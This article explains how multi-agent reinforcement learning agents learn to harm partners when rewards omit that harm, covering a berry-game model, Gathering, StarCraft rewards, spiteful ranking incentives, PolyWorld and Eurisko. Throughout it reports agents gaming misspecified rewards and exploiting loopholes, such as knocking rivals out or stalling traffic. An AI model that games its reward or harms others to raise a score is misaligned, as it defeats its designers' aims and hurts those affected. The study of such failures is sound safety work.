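# When a game's reward leaves out harm to other players: how agents come to hurt their partners, how it is detected and how designers respond

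## What does it mean for a game to leave out the cost of harm?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a formula turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever brought high reward. Much of this work takes place in games, which are easy to simulate and already have a score. In a game with several players, the designer has to decide what each agent's reward will count, and the simplest choice is that agent's own score. What happens to the other players then matters only to the extent that it affects that score. If hurting another player raises the score, and nothing in the reward or the rules penalizes the agent for it, training tends to produce agents that hurt other players.

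A game's reward leaves out harm when hurting another player lowers neither the agent's reward now nor the reward it can expect later in the game. Most of the evidence about such harm comes from simulations, where the victim is usually another program. Computer scientists see the problem as a kind of badly written objective, and economists have studied the same structure in farms and factories for a century.

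### Players, rewards and policies

The usual mathematical model is the Markov game, which proceeds in steps. At each step the game is in some state (for example, where everyone stands and how much food is left), and each player chooses an action. The state and the players' actions together determine the probability of each possible next state and, through each player's reward function, the reward that player receives. A player's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and may involve chance. In *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Littman (1994) offered the model as an alternative to the single-agent model, which could treat other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour.

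Training aims at the policy with the highest expected total reward. For player *i* that total is

V_i = expected value of r_i(0) + γ·r_i(1) + γ²·r_i(2) + …

where r_i(t) is the player's reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) uses this form for a two-player hunting game. The definition in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops the game after a fixed number of steps instead, which makes for easier sums.

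A game can leave out harm because a player's reward function depends on everyone's actions but need not depend on anyone else's reward. Two players may each be able to ruin the other while neither one's reward includes a term for how the other is doing. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) distinguishes games whose rewards always sum to zero, games in which all players receive the same reward, and mixtures of the two. No player can profit from a partner's loss when rewards are identical, and in a zero-sum game one player's gain is always a loss to others. Harm missing from the reward is mostly a problem in mixed games, where all the players could do reasonably well but one can do better still at another's expense.

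### Rewards that miss the point

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so the reward in the code is a proxy for a true objective that may exist only in the designer's head. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy misspecified if it doesn't rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a closely related test for policies in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if some change of policy raises the total on one and lowers it on the other.

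Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of equal value to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, which is the value to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, though the owner would much prefer the two rooms. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but it becomes harmful when the omitted part can outweigh the part that remains. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, once policies may randomise freely, a proxy can rule out such conflicts only if it ranks all policies just as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem shows when these conflicts are possible, but not how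 often training produces the bad policies.

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving its purpose. The standard single-player example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which a boat in the racing game CoastRunners received the game's score as its reward. The boat circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored about 20 percent more than human players without completing the course.

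An agent often needs no such cleverness to harm a bystander. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a robot whose reward covers only moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because a reward that covers one aspect of the world leaves the agent indifferent to the rest, and even a tiny advantage is then enough reason to break the vase. They add that side effects are only a stand-in for the real concern, which is damage to the interests of others, so a side effect that everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented. Unlike a vase, a partner, meaning another player whom the designer wants the agent to work with or at least not to hurt, has interests, and a game often measures them with a score. Difficulty of measurement is therefore not always the reason they are left out of the reward. *Consequences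 of Misaligned AI* (2021) lists it as one cause of such omissions, along with designer error and high engineering costs.

### Ten berries a round

A small game shows the whole mechanism. Two players, the agent and its partner, pick berries. Ten berries ripen each round, a player can pick at most 8, and whatever nobody picks rots. Two peaceful players take 5 each. The agent has one extra move: it can shove its partner out of the game for 20 rounds. The shove takes no time and costs nothing. The partner cannot shove back, and on its return it picks berries as before. (The set-up is a bare cousin of Gathering, an apple-collecting game in which agents can knock each other out for a while.)

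| Berries over 20 rounds | Agent | Partner | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| After a shove | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Difference | +60 | −100 | −40 |

Each round, the agent gains 3 berries and the partner loses 5. The other 2 rot on the bushes because one player cannot pick all ten, so the pair loses 40 berries over 20 rounds.

Now suppose the agent's reward is the number of berries it picks. Early in training it acts more or less at random, so it opens only some games with a shove. Those games tend to bring in more berries. The learning rule raises the probability of whatever came before the higher totals, and an agent that learns the game well ends up shoving every time, because 160 is more than 100. The code has no bug, and the agent needs no hostility towards its partner. It does not need to represent the partner as anything more than an obstacle that removes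 berries. The 100 berries the partner loses are not part of the reward that training increases. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents in the dungeon game NetHack, many of which camped on the early levels killing monsters for points. The agents were maximising the feedback they got and had no knowledge that anyone disapproved.

For shoving to be the agent's better choice, the harm must carry no penalty and must also bring some gain. If the picking limit is lowered from 8 to 5, the agent collects 100 berries whether it shoves or not, so it has no reason to prefer either. With a limit of 6, it collects 20 more berries by shoving, which is enough to make shoving the better choice.

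A less capable learner might never discover the shove, and its designer might then conclude that the game was safe. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found something similar in a traffic simulation. They rewarded an agent for high average speed, although the aim was short journeys. Smaller models merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped their car on the ramp and left it there. The drivers on the highway, who were far more numerous, no longer had to brake, so average speed rose even though the stopped car's passengers went nowhere.

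### Where the fault can lie

Suppose the berry designer wanted both players fed. The reward counts only the agent's own berries, so harming the other player carries no penalty. The designer might subtract 20 berries from the reward for each shove, but that penalty is too small, because the agent still nets 140 by shoving, compared with 100 for playing peacefully.

There is a little evidence that omitting a cost does more damage than underweighting it. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards for simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. Four gave some consideration too little weight, and only one of these lowered the true reward. Two left out a cost entirely (the political cost of distancing rules in one, the money cost of treatment in the other), and both lowered the true reward. Six cases are limited evidence, and the costs did not fall on a rival player.

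A reward can also go up when the partner loses. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes each agent by the weight it places on the welfare of others. A weight of 1 means that others count as much as oneself, 0 means that they do not count, and −1 means that harming them is worth as much as benefiting oneself. The base berry game has a weight of 0. With a weight of −1, the agent's total is its own berries minus its partner's, which comes to 0 without a shove and 160 after one. Agents with these two weights behave alike in the base game but differently when the picking limit is lowered to 5, because the agent with weight 0 then gains nothing from a shove while the agent with weight −1 still gains 100 points.

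Designers can reward harm without meaning to. Dharna and colleagues describe the case of PAIRED, a training method in which one program designs practice levels for two others, the protagonist and the antagonist. The first program's reward was the amount by which the antagonist outscored the protagonist, which was supposed to produce levels that were hard but possible. In a robotics version, where it could apply forces to the learners' joints, it seems to have told the two apart and pushed much harder on the protagonist. The researchers never fully worked out how it distinguished them, but its reward increased when it hindered the protagonist and helped the antagonist.

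The reward may also be adequate while the game world lacks a consequence that harm would really have. Suppose real berry bushes need two people to water them, and the crop falls from 10 berries a round to 4 when one person is gone. Shoving would then leave the agent with 80 berries instead of 100, so an agent rewarded only for its own berries would learn to leave its partner alone. If the simulation keeps the crop at 10, the agent learns to shove because the simulation is wrong. Krakovna and colleagues trace such errors to details the designer did not think of. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from flawed environments because the first need a new reward and the second a new simulator, but they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. It is fuzzy in the berry game, where a designer could leave the simulated crop unchanged and deduct the missing berries from the reward, and the agent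 would receive the same total reward.

### The same problem in economics

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one whose action causes it. The standard example is pollution. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains that a polluter weighs its own costs against its own profits and ignores the costs to everyone downwind, so it produces more than would be best for all of them together. In the berry game, an agent loses nothing by shoving its partner, who loses 100 berries. Pigou's examples in *The Economics of Welfare* include a landowner who preserves game animals and lets rabbits overrun a neighbour's fields. He calls such effects "incidental uncharged disservices". The phrase fits the shove except for the word "incidental", because the rabbits are a by-product of the landowner's business, whereas the partner's absence is what brings the agent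 its extra berries.

Helbling also reports Ronald Coase's argument that the parties can sometimes resolve an externality by bargaining. In the berry game, the partner would give up to 100 berries to stay in the game and the agent would accept anything over 60, so a transfer of 80 would leave both better off than a shove. But the game has no move for handing over berries and no way to make the agent keep a deal.

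Learning agents reproduce the economists' pattern quite closely. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) compares games that differ in who bears the harm an action causes. In one, neighbours who choose the same resource split its value, so an agent that crowds others also hurts itself. In another, the acting agent bears none of the harm. Agents in that game that learn only from their own rewards settle into a tragedy of the commons, in which each pursues its own gain and the group does worse. Agents whose learning signal includes their neighbours' rewards reach the best outcome for the group. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, models the same gap between two parties. The agent's actions determine the other party's reward, but the agent's own reward reflects this effect only through payments that the other party chooses to make.

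Ng and colleagues regard many of the well-known stories about dangerous AI as variations on the tragedy of the commons. The parallel is good but limited, because a government has to take a polluter's interests as given, while an agent's designer writes the agent's interests. The designer can therefore penalize the agent for damage, as what economists call a Pigouvian tax does, and can also put the partner's berries directly into the agent's reward.

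### When a shove is good play

Whether the shove is a fault depends on what game the designer intended. In a tournament where the player with the most berries wins and the rules allow shoving, the agent may well learn the same policy as before, but there it is playing well. The two agents in Littman's paper had diametrically opposed goals, and in such a game an agent succeeds by holding its opponent back.

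Whether the reward is misspecified depends on how it compares with what the designer wanted. If the designer wanted as many berries picked as possible, the reward is misspecified, because a shove raises the agent's reward from 100 to 160 while lowering the true total from 200 to 160. If the designer cared only about the agent's haul, the reward matches the goal. The answer can also depend on what the designer means by harm. If the picking limit is raised to 10, a shove gains the agent 100 berries and loses the partner 100, so the total stays at 200. A designer who counts total berries would not object to that shove, but one who wants the partner unharmed still would.

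Older writers drew a similar line for people. John Stuart Mill observes in *On Liberty* that whoever wins a contest or a competitive examination gains from the losers' disappointment, and that society rightly protects the losers only against fraud, treachery and force. Pigou argues that a firm introducing better machinery should not count its rivals' losses as a social cost, because the rivals' customers gain as much through lower prices. The shove in the base game fails both tests, because it is force and the 40 berries that rot go to nobody. But a game can permit force, as boxing does, and its players may value the contest more than the berries.

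Krakovna and colleagues find that in machine learning, too, whether exploiting a loophole counts as a failure depends on the researcher's purpose. If the purpose is to test whether an algorithm can get a high score, a loophole is as good as any other route, and finding one shows ability. A researcher with that purpose would record the 160 berries as a success, but someone building a helper for a human berry-picker would have to change the reward.

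## What do trained agents do when attacking another player costs nothing?

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents to collect apples in a game where either player could knock the other out for a while. Attacking neither earned nor lost points. The agents attacked more when apples were scarce and when a knocked-out player stayed away longer.

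### Apples and a beam

In the game Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives 1 point and grows back after a set number of steps. A player can also fire a beam in the direction it faces, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set number of steps. Neither player gains or loses points for a hit, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition while the other player is gone.

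Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from each action. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate but sometimes took a random one to explore. The two agents learned independently, each treating the other as part of the environment. Each game lasted 1,000 steps, and training lasted 40 million steps. Leibo and colleagues repeated the training with different regrowth times for the apples and different removal times for the players. They measured aggression by how often the agents fired relative to the time both players were in the game.

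Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed a player for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Any later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases.

The berry game helps to explain both effects. If 16 berries ripened each round instead of 10, both players could pick their limit of 8, and the agent would gain nothing from a shove. Leibo and colleagues explain the peace they saw at very high abundance in the same way: the apples came back faster than one agent could collect them. Removal time matters because an attack deducts no points but takes time the agent could spend collecting apples. Suppose a shove took two rounds, in which the agent would otherwise have picked 10 berries. At 3 extra berries a round, the agent would come out ahead only if its partner stayed away for at least 4 rounds. Leibo and colleagues call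 the removal time the "cost of conflict", which describes the victim's loss, but the attacker gains more from a longer removal.

The researchers deliberately set no penalty for hitting the other player, to see whether competition over apples would be enough to produce conflict. The experiment therefore shows what ordinary reinforcement learning can do when attacks go unpenalized, but not how often designers leave out the penalty by accident. Because the penalty stayed at zero throughout, the results also don't show how large a penalty would have prevented conflict. Both players were programs, with networks that are small by today's standards.

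### Turning policies into payoffs

Leibo and colleagues also wanted to know whether Gathering was a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the others although all do better if nobody does. In the textbook version, two players each choose once, either to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

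1. R > P: both players cooperating is better than both defecting.
2. R > S: cooperating with a cooperator is better than being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation is better than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited.
4. T > R or P > S: there is some reason to defect.

The first half of the last condition is greed, which means a player gains by defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating. The second half is fear, which means a player does better by defecting when the other player defects. A game with both is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game with only greed is Chicken, and a game with only fear is a Stag Hunt.

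The berry game fits this scheme if the partner can shove back. Suppose that when both players try to shove, a coin toss decides who is out for the 20 rounds. Then R is 100, T is 160, S is 0 and P is 80, the average of 160 and 0. All four conditions hold, with both greed and fear, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the picking limit falls to 5, T drops to 100 and only fear remains. If the limit rises to 10, a fight no longer wastes berries, so P equals R and the game is no longer a social dilemma.

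An agent in Gathering is more or less aggressive over a whole game, rather than cooperating or defecting in a single move, so Leibo and colleagues estimated the four payoffs by experiment. They used policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They drew pairs of policies from these groups, had them play each other, and entered the rewards in the matching cell of a two-by-two table, repeating this until the averages settled. They did the same for each combination of regrowth and removal times. The resulting empirical payoff matrices treat the choice between the two kinds of policy as if it were a single move.

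Most of the settings that met the four conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove a rival and take all the apples. Fear arose because two aggressive agents tended to take turns knocking each other out, which gave each some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never fired back and never got that time, so S was lower than P.

I would not lean too hard on the exact payoffs, one might say, since they depend on where the policies came from.

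A policy trained where apples are plentiful may forage badly where they are scarce. The matrix therefore compares two learned policies and does not give the payoffs of the best peaceful and best aggressive play.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extends the definition to larger groups. It compares the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors for each possible number of cooperators, and drops the third condition. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test games, still builds on both definitions.

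### Why larger networks attacked more

Leibo and colleagues compared Gathering with Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Defecting means hunting alone, which hurts the other wolf only by leaving it out. The agents hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the distance was longer. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. The payoff matrices for Wolfpack included all three classic dilemmas.

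When Leibo and colleagues gave agents larger neural networks, the agents fired more in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack. The researchers attribute both results to a larger network's ability to learn whichever behaviour is more difficult. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player, but it has to track the other player's movements to hit them. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy and coordinating with a partner is hard. A payoff matrix doesn't capture this difference because it shows what each policy earns, not how hard the policy is to learn.

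*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary for general readers, adds that the larger network was more aggressive in Gathering however scarce the apples were. The comparison covers only two network sizes, but it fits the traffic experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which only the larger models found the trick of stopping on the ramp.

Agents also defected more in both games when they gave more weight to future rewards. In Gathering, this is probably because an attack benefits the attacker only later, when it can collect apples undisturbed. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less. In Gathering, the extra experience helped them more with dodging the beam than with aiming it.

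### Newer uses of the same games

Recent papers tend to use Gathering and related games for new purposes instead of repeating the original training runs. In one related game, Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never grow back in a patch that players have stripped, so everyone does better if everyone picks slowly. *Gossip Agents* (2026) recounts earlier research in which Harvest players could also knock each other out with a beam. By the end of training, the agents used the beam to keep rivals out of the game, and the apples lasted because fewer players were picking them. A designer who tracked only the supply of apples would have wrongly concluded that the agents had learned restraint.

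Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write a program that all ten players ran in a version of Gathering, then revise it to raise the average score. In one condition the model received only that average, and in the other it also received measures such as how evenly the players shared the apples and how much of the time they were in the game. With the extra measures, the models wrote programs that gave each player the territory nearest to it and never attacked, whereas with the average alone they wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted moves. The scores were nearly the same, at 3.53 apples per step against 3.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 4.59 against 4.58 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

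The incentives here differ from those behind the 2017 result, so this is not a replication of it. Every player runs the same program and the score averages over all of them, so an attack lowers the score if the victim loses more apples than the attacker gains. Self-interest of the kind that drove the original agents therefore can't explain the combat routines. They look more like something the models include out of habit when a game has a beam, and the small gap in scores suggests that they did little damage.

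### What other games charge for harm

Many later environments penalize the attacker. Hughes and colleagues used Harvest and a game called Cleanup, in which apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water supply. They gave players a beam that, when it hits, takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the player who fires. In Gather, a game from the MAgent2 software library, hundreds of agents compete for food and can kill each other with a single attack. The official documentation, Farama Foundation's *Gather*, lists a penalty of 0.1 for attacking. *Decentralized Mean Field Games* (2021) uses a version with a penalty of 2 and larger rewards for food.

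The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of battles between a team of learning agents and an army that the game controls. Agents cannot attack their own side, so the harm to look for is letting an ally die. The default reward counts damage to enemies, enemies killed and victory, according to *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019). *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) gives the default bonuses as 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for killing them all. *UneVEn* (2020) reports that allied losses count only if the researcher switches on an option, which by default weights an ally's death half as much as an enemy's.

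| Game | Harm | Points the agent loses | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering (Leibo and colleagues) | Knocking a rival out | 0 | Apple: +1 |
| Cleanup and Harvest (Hughes and colleagues) | Fining a rival 50 points | 1 | Apple: +1 |
| Gather, default settings (Farama Foundation) | Killing a rival | 0.1 | Food: +5 |
| Gather, other settings (*Decentralized Mean Field Games*) | Killing a rival | 2 | Food: +60 |
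| StarCraft, default reward (*UneVEn*) | Letting an ally die | 0 | Enemy killed: +10 |
| StarCraft, optional penalty (*UneVEn*) | Letting an ally die | 5, plus half the health lost | Enemy killed: +10 |

The penalty for attacking in Gather is small. With the default settings, the reward for one piece of food offsets the penalty for 50 attacks, while the victim loses 1 point for dying and all the food it would have eaten later. According to the documentation, agents may attack each other once food is scarce. *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) reports an experiment with the same rewards and penalties for attacking, dying and eating. With 225 agents on the map, they gathered food and left each other alone. With 630, the agents near the food rushed towards it, and those further away formed groups and started killing. The small penalty did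 not remove the effect of scarcity that Leibo and colleagues had found when attacking carried no penalty.

The fining beam works differently, because the target stays in the game and goes on picking apples. An agent rewarded only for apples has little reason to give up points to fine another player. Hughes and colleagues included the beam as a means of punishment. In Harvest, agents also penalized for falling behind the others did use it to stop overpicking, though the group lost a great deal to the fines. In the versions of Cleanup that Gallego and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) use, a hit also removes the target for 25 steps. The attacker still loses 1 point, but it recovers that point if the target's absence lets it pick one extra apple. A selfish agent's incentive to fire can therefore differ between papers that both report results for "Cleanup".

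In StarCraft, the missing penalty for harm to allies matters less than the table suggests. In the battle between five allied and six enemy marines, killing all six enemies earns 260 points in bonuses, including 200 for winning, whether five allies survive or only one. But a dead ally can't help win the battle, so the win bonus already gives agents some incentive to keep each other alive. *UNeVEn* finds that adding the penalty makes little difference to performance on most maps and improves it on some. The improvement may have another cause, since the default code takes the absolute value of the reward and can therefore reward agents when enemy shields recharge. Win rates also don't show how many allies died. *Two-Bridge* (2026), a newer StarCraft benchmark, subtracts damage to friendly units at the same rate as it adds damage to enemies.

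### When a rival's loss counts as a gain

In some games, players gain directly from harming others. In *Neural MMO* (2019), a survival game with many players, each point of damage transfers one unit of food and one of water from the target to the attacker. MAgent2 also has a team game called Battle, for which the Farama Foundation lists a reward of 0.2 for hitting an opponent. The designers of these games wanted fighting, but ranking players against each other can create the same incentive in a game where nobody wanted them to fight.

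*Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) includes a model of sabotage in contests where an entrant's chance of winning is its share of total output. Suppose four entrants each produce 10 units, giving each a 25 percent chance, and one of them can halve the output of any rival it sabotages. Sabotaging one rival raises the saboteur's chance to 10 in 35, or about 29 percent, sabotaging two raises it to 33 percent, and sabotaging all three raises it to 40 percent. Each act of sabotage raises the saboteur's chance by more than the last, so an entrant with reason to sabotage one rival has reason to sabotage them all.

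In *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes the same problem in tournaments for cooperative AI. People submit strategies, every strategy plays every other, and the organisers usually reward the top-ranked ones. Oesterheld imagines that a player sometimes gets the chance to secretly make an opponent lose 100 points without changing its own score. A player rewarded in proportion to its own points has no reason to do this, but one rewarded for its rank would even give up a few points for the chance, because the opponent may drop below it.

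An agent can have a strong incentive to shove another player even when the shove brings it no extra berries, as in the berry game with a picking limit of 5. If the prize goes to whoever has more berries, a shove turns a 100–100 draw into a 100–0 win. The agent would still win if it lost 99 of its own berries by shoving.

Paying entrants by points would solve this, but Oesterheld thinks it is impractical, partly because it would pay people just for entering. He proposes randomly splitting the entrants into two groups. Strategies in the first group play only against strategies in the second, and the organisers rank each group separately. No strategy plays an opponent it is ranked against, so it cannot improve its rank by lowering an opponent's score.

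With 40 entrants, the split means each strategy meets about 20 opponents instead of 39, so its score is a less reliable measure of its quality. Outsiders could also undo the split. If the organisers publish the strategies, anyone can run the full tournament and announce a different winner, and if they publish the scores, people can compare the two groups anyway. Publishing only the rankings would prevent the comparison, but it would also hide whether second place was close to first.

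How much this matters depends on the game and the number of players. Oesterheld guesses that spite has made little difference in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where there are few ways to hurt an opponent at little loss to oneself. In a large field, a random opponent is also unlikely to be a close rival. But if only two entrants have a real chance of winning and can recognise each other, their games against each other are effectively zero-sum. The Concordia contest for language-model agents, which was meant to encourage cooperation, also ranked its entrants. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that the organisers compared them mainly by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. Such a ranking gives entrants a reason for spite only if they play against each other.

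Developers can create the same incentive during training if they keep whichever agent scores highest in a group. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton worry that an agent selected this way might come to value harming others for its own sake, and might continue to do so where there is no ranking. They present no experiment to test this hypothesis, and they are not confident that developers could prevent the problem. Among other measures, they suggest selecting agents by absolute rather than relative performance.

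Absolute scores and split groups both remove the direct reward for another player's loss, but an agent may still gain from what that player leaves behind. Suppose two berry pickers compete for first place in the same group, and each plays one game against a partner from the other group. With a picking limit of 5, both finish with 100 berries, and shoving a partner gains nothing. With the original limit of 8, the one that shoves its partner finishes with 160 and wins.

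## What happens when the game world leaves out a cost that harm would really have?

Harm can be rewarded when the simulated world leaves out a consequence it would have in reality. In early versions of PolyWorld, an artificial-life simulation, parents gave up no energy to produce young, and colonies evolved whose members killed and ate each other. A program called Eurisko, which designed fleets for a 1982 tournament of imaginary space battles, used a loophole that made it worthwhile for a damaged ship to sink itself. No people were harmed in either case, since PolyWorld's creatures were programs and the ships' crews were numbers on a design sheet.

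### Free energy in PolyWorld

*Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes PolyWorld, a flat world that Larry Yaeger built at Apple in the early 1990s. Small neural networks control its creatures, which eat, mate, fight and move. Every action uses energy, and eating restores it. A dead creature turns into food. An attack drains the victim's health but not its value as food, so a creature can kill a neighbour and still get a full meal from the body.

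PolyWorld has no score once a population can sustain itself by breeding. Creatures that survive and breed pass on their genes, so what evolves depends on the rules of the world.

In the early versions, a newborn's energy did not come from its parents. If, for illustration, two parents held 50 units each and their child started life with 40, the family's total would rise from 100 to 140 at birth, and any creature that ate the child would gain energy that the parents had not given up. Yaeger calls this "an essentially free energy source". He named the species that exploited it the "indolent cannibals". They hardly moved away from their parents or offspring, and they mated with each other, fought, killed and ate the dead.

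Yaeger then changed the rules so that a child's starting energy came out of its parents' own. A gene now sets the fraction of its remaining energy that each parent gives, and the child starts with the sum of the two contributions, so the family's total in the example stays at 100. After the change, the cannibals appeared only in occasional outbreaks near the corners of the world, where creatures that moved badly tended to collect.

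Fighting continued. One of the more recent species, the "dervishes", turned in tight circles to avoid falling off the world's deadly edges. Their populations kept shifting between more and less predation, and Yaeger saw waves of fighting spread from one to the next. In the latest run, some creatures sought out food and circled it while they ate. But Yaeger was rewriting the program throughout, including the creatures' nervous systems, so the new energy rule may not explain the new behaviour.

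Boing Boing, repeating an entry from Krakovna's list of similar cases, traces the sedentary life of a species in the PolyWorld simulation to the missing energy cost of birth, which fits Yaeger's account. The species lived in colonies, whose main advantage was that a mate was always close by. The colonies evolved even when Yaeger removed all the food that dead creatures left behind, so eating mattered less than the usual story suggests, in which the species bred in order to eat its young. Yaeger (1993), in *PolyWorld*, a conference talk, therefore calls the word "cannibal" "somewhat of a misnomer".

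### Eurisko's fleets

In the wargame Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, won the American national tournaments of 1981 and 1982 with fleets from his program Eurisko. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that the program simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one and turned the differences into new design rules. He checked the results about every twelve hours and threw out rules he thought were wrong. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win.

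Most of the other players in 1981 brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 50 ships while destroying the whole enemy fleet. Those losses didn't reduce its chances in the next round, because the organisers restored a winner's fleet to its original state after every battle.

Under the rules, losing crew affected a battle only if too few people remained to run the ship. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, and the ship fought on as well as before.

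After the 1981 tournament, the organisers banned repairs. This took away the purpose of a tiny, almost unhittable ship in Eurisko's fleet, which could have held off defeat alone while the other ships withdrew and were repaired. The organisers also made it slower to swap damaged warships for fresh ones from the rear. But Lenat writes in a companion paper that the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

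That single sentence is good evidence that the loophole existed, but it doesn't show whether a ship ever sank itself in the tournament. Lenat credits the 1982 final to a different design, a ship with great firepower and practically no defence, whose presence made the opponent resign without firing a shot. Johnson (1984) interviewed Lenat for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, which describes both victories without mentioning the self-sinking ships. The blog Hobby Pages (2025) reports an unsuccessful search for a listing of the 1982 fleet.

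Later accounts of Eurisko's fleets are more dramatic. Koster's *How David Beats Goliath* quotes a *New Yorker* article in which Eurisko's solutions include sending "a thousand defenseless and immobile ships into battle" and sinking ships as soon as they are damaged. Neither real fleet matches the description of a thousand defenseless, immobile ships. The 1981 fleet had 96 ships with thick armour, and most ships in the 1982 fleet had no armour but were very fast.

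At least one person involved thought of charging for lost crews. Doug Housman, who ran some of the tournament play, drafted new rules in a file dated February 1982, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982). He proposed settling long battles by comparing what each side had lost. A destroyed or abandoned ship would count at its full price, and each crew member lost from a working ship would count as 1 million credits. That is a small amount in this game, where a trillion credits spread over 96 ships comes to more than 10 billion per ship. A crew of 101 would be worth about 1 percent of an average ship.

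The draft would also have let players abandon damaged ships. One commenter thought a fleet's agility depended only on the ships still in formation. If so, players could have kept a fleet agile by abandoning a ship instead of sinking it. The draft doesn't show which of these ideas the organisers adopted. Lenat's list of changes for 1983 includes no rule against self-sinking. According to Johnson, the organisers told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won again, and he stayed away.

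Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so for him exploiting the loopholes was good play. The loopholes would have been a flaw if a navy had used the same rules to plan real battles, and Lenat doubted that much of what Eurisko found would apply to real ships.

### Partners who come back, and partners who remember

Restoring a fleet after every battle is a form of free respawning, in which a destroyed player or piece returns unharmed. It is common in games. In Gathering the victim came back after the removal time, and players also respawn in Minecraft, where researchers have since tested language-model agents. With respawning, a player loses little when its own ships are destroyed, but removing respawning does not necessarily protect a rival. In the berry game, for example, if a shove removed the partner for good, the agent would collect 320 berries over 40 rounds instead of the 200 it gets by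 staying peaceful.

The berry game also leaves out retaliation. Over 40 rounds, an agent that shoves its partner once gets 260 berries, 160 while the partner is away and 100 after it returns. If the partner could remember the attack and shove back as soon as it returned, the agent would spend the second 20 rounds out of the game and finish with 160, less than the 200 it would have had if neither had shoved. Retaliation can deter an agent in training only if the partners it trains with actually retaliate. Some of PolyWorld's creatures evolved to fight back when attacked, and the dervishes' behaviour reminded Yaeger of tit for tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move.

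### A partner who tends the bushes

A designer can give the agent a reason to want its partner around, as with the bushes that needed two people to water them. Suppose this time that only the partner tends the bushes. After a shove, they still bear 10 berries a round for five rounds, but only 2 a round from the sixth on. An agent that shoves at the start now gets 8×5 + 2×15 = 70 berries over 20 rounds, less than the 100 it gets without shoving.

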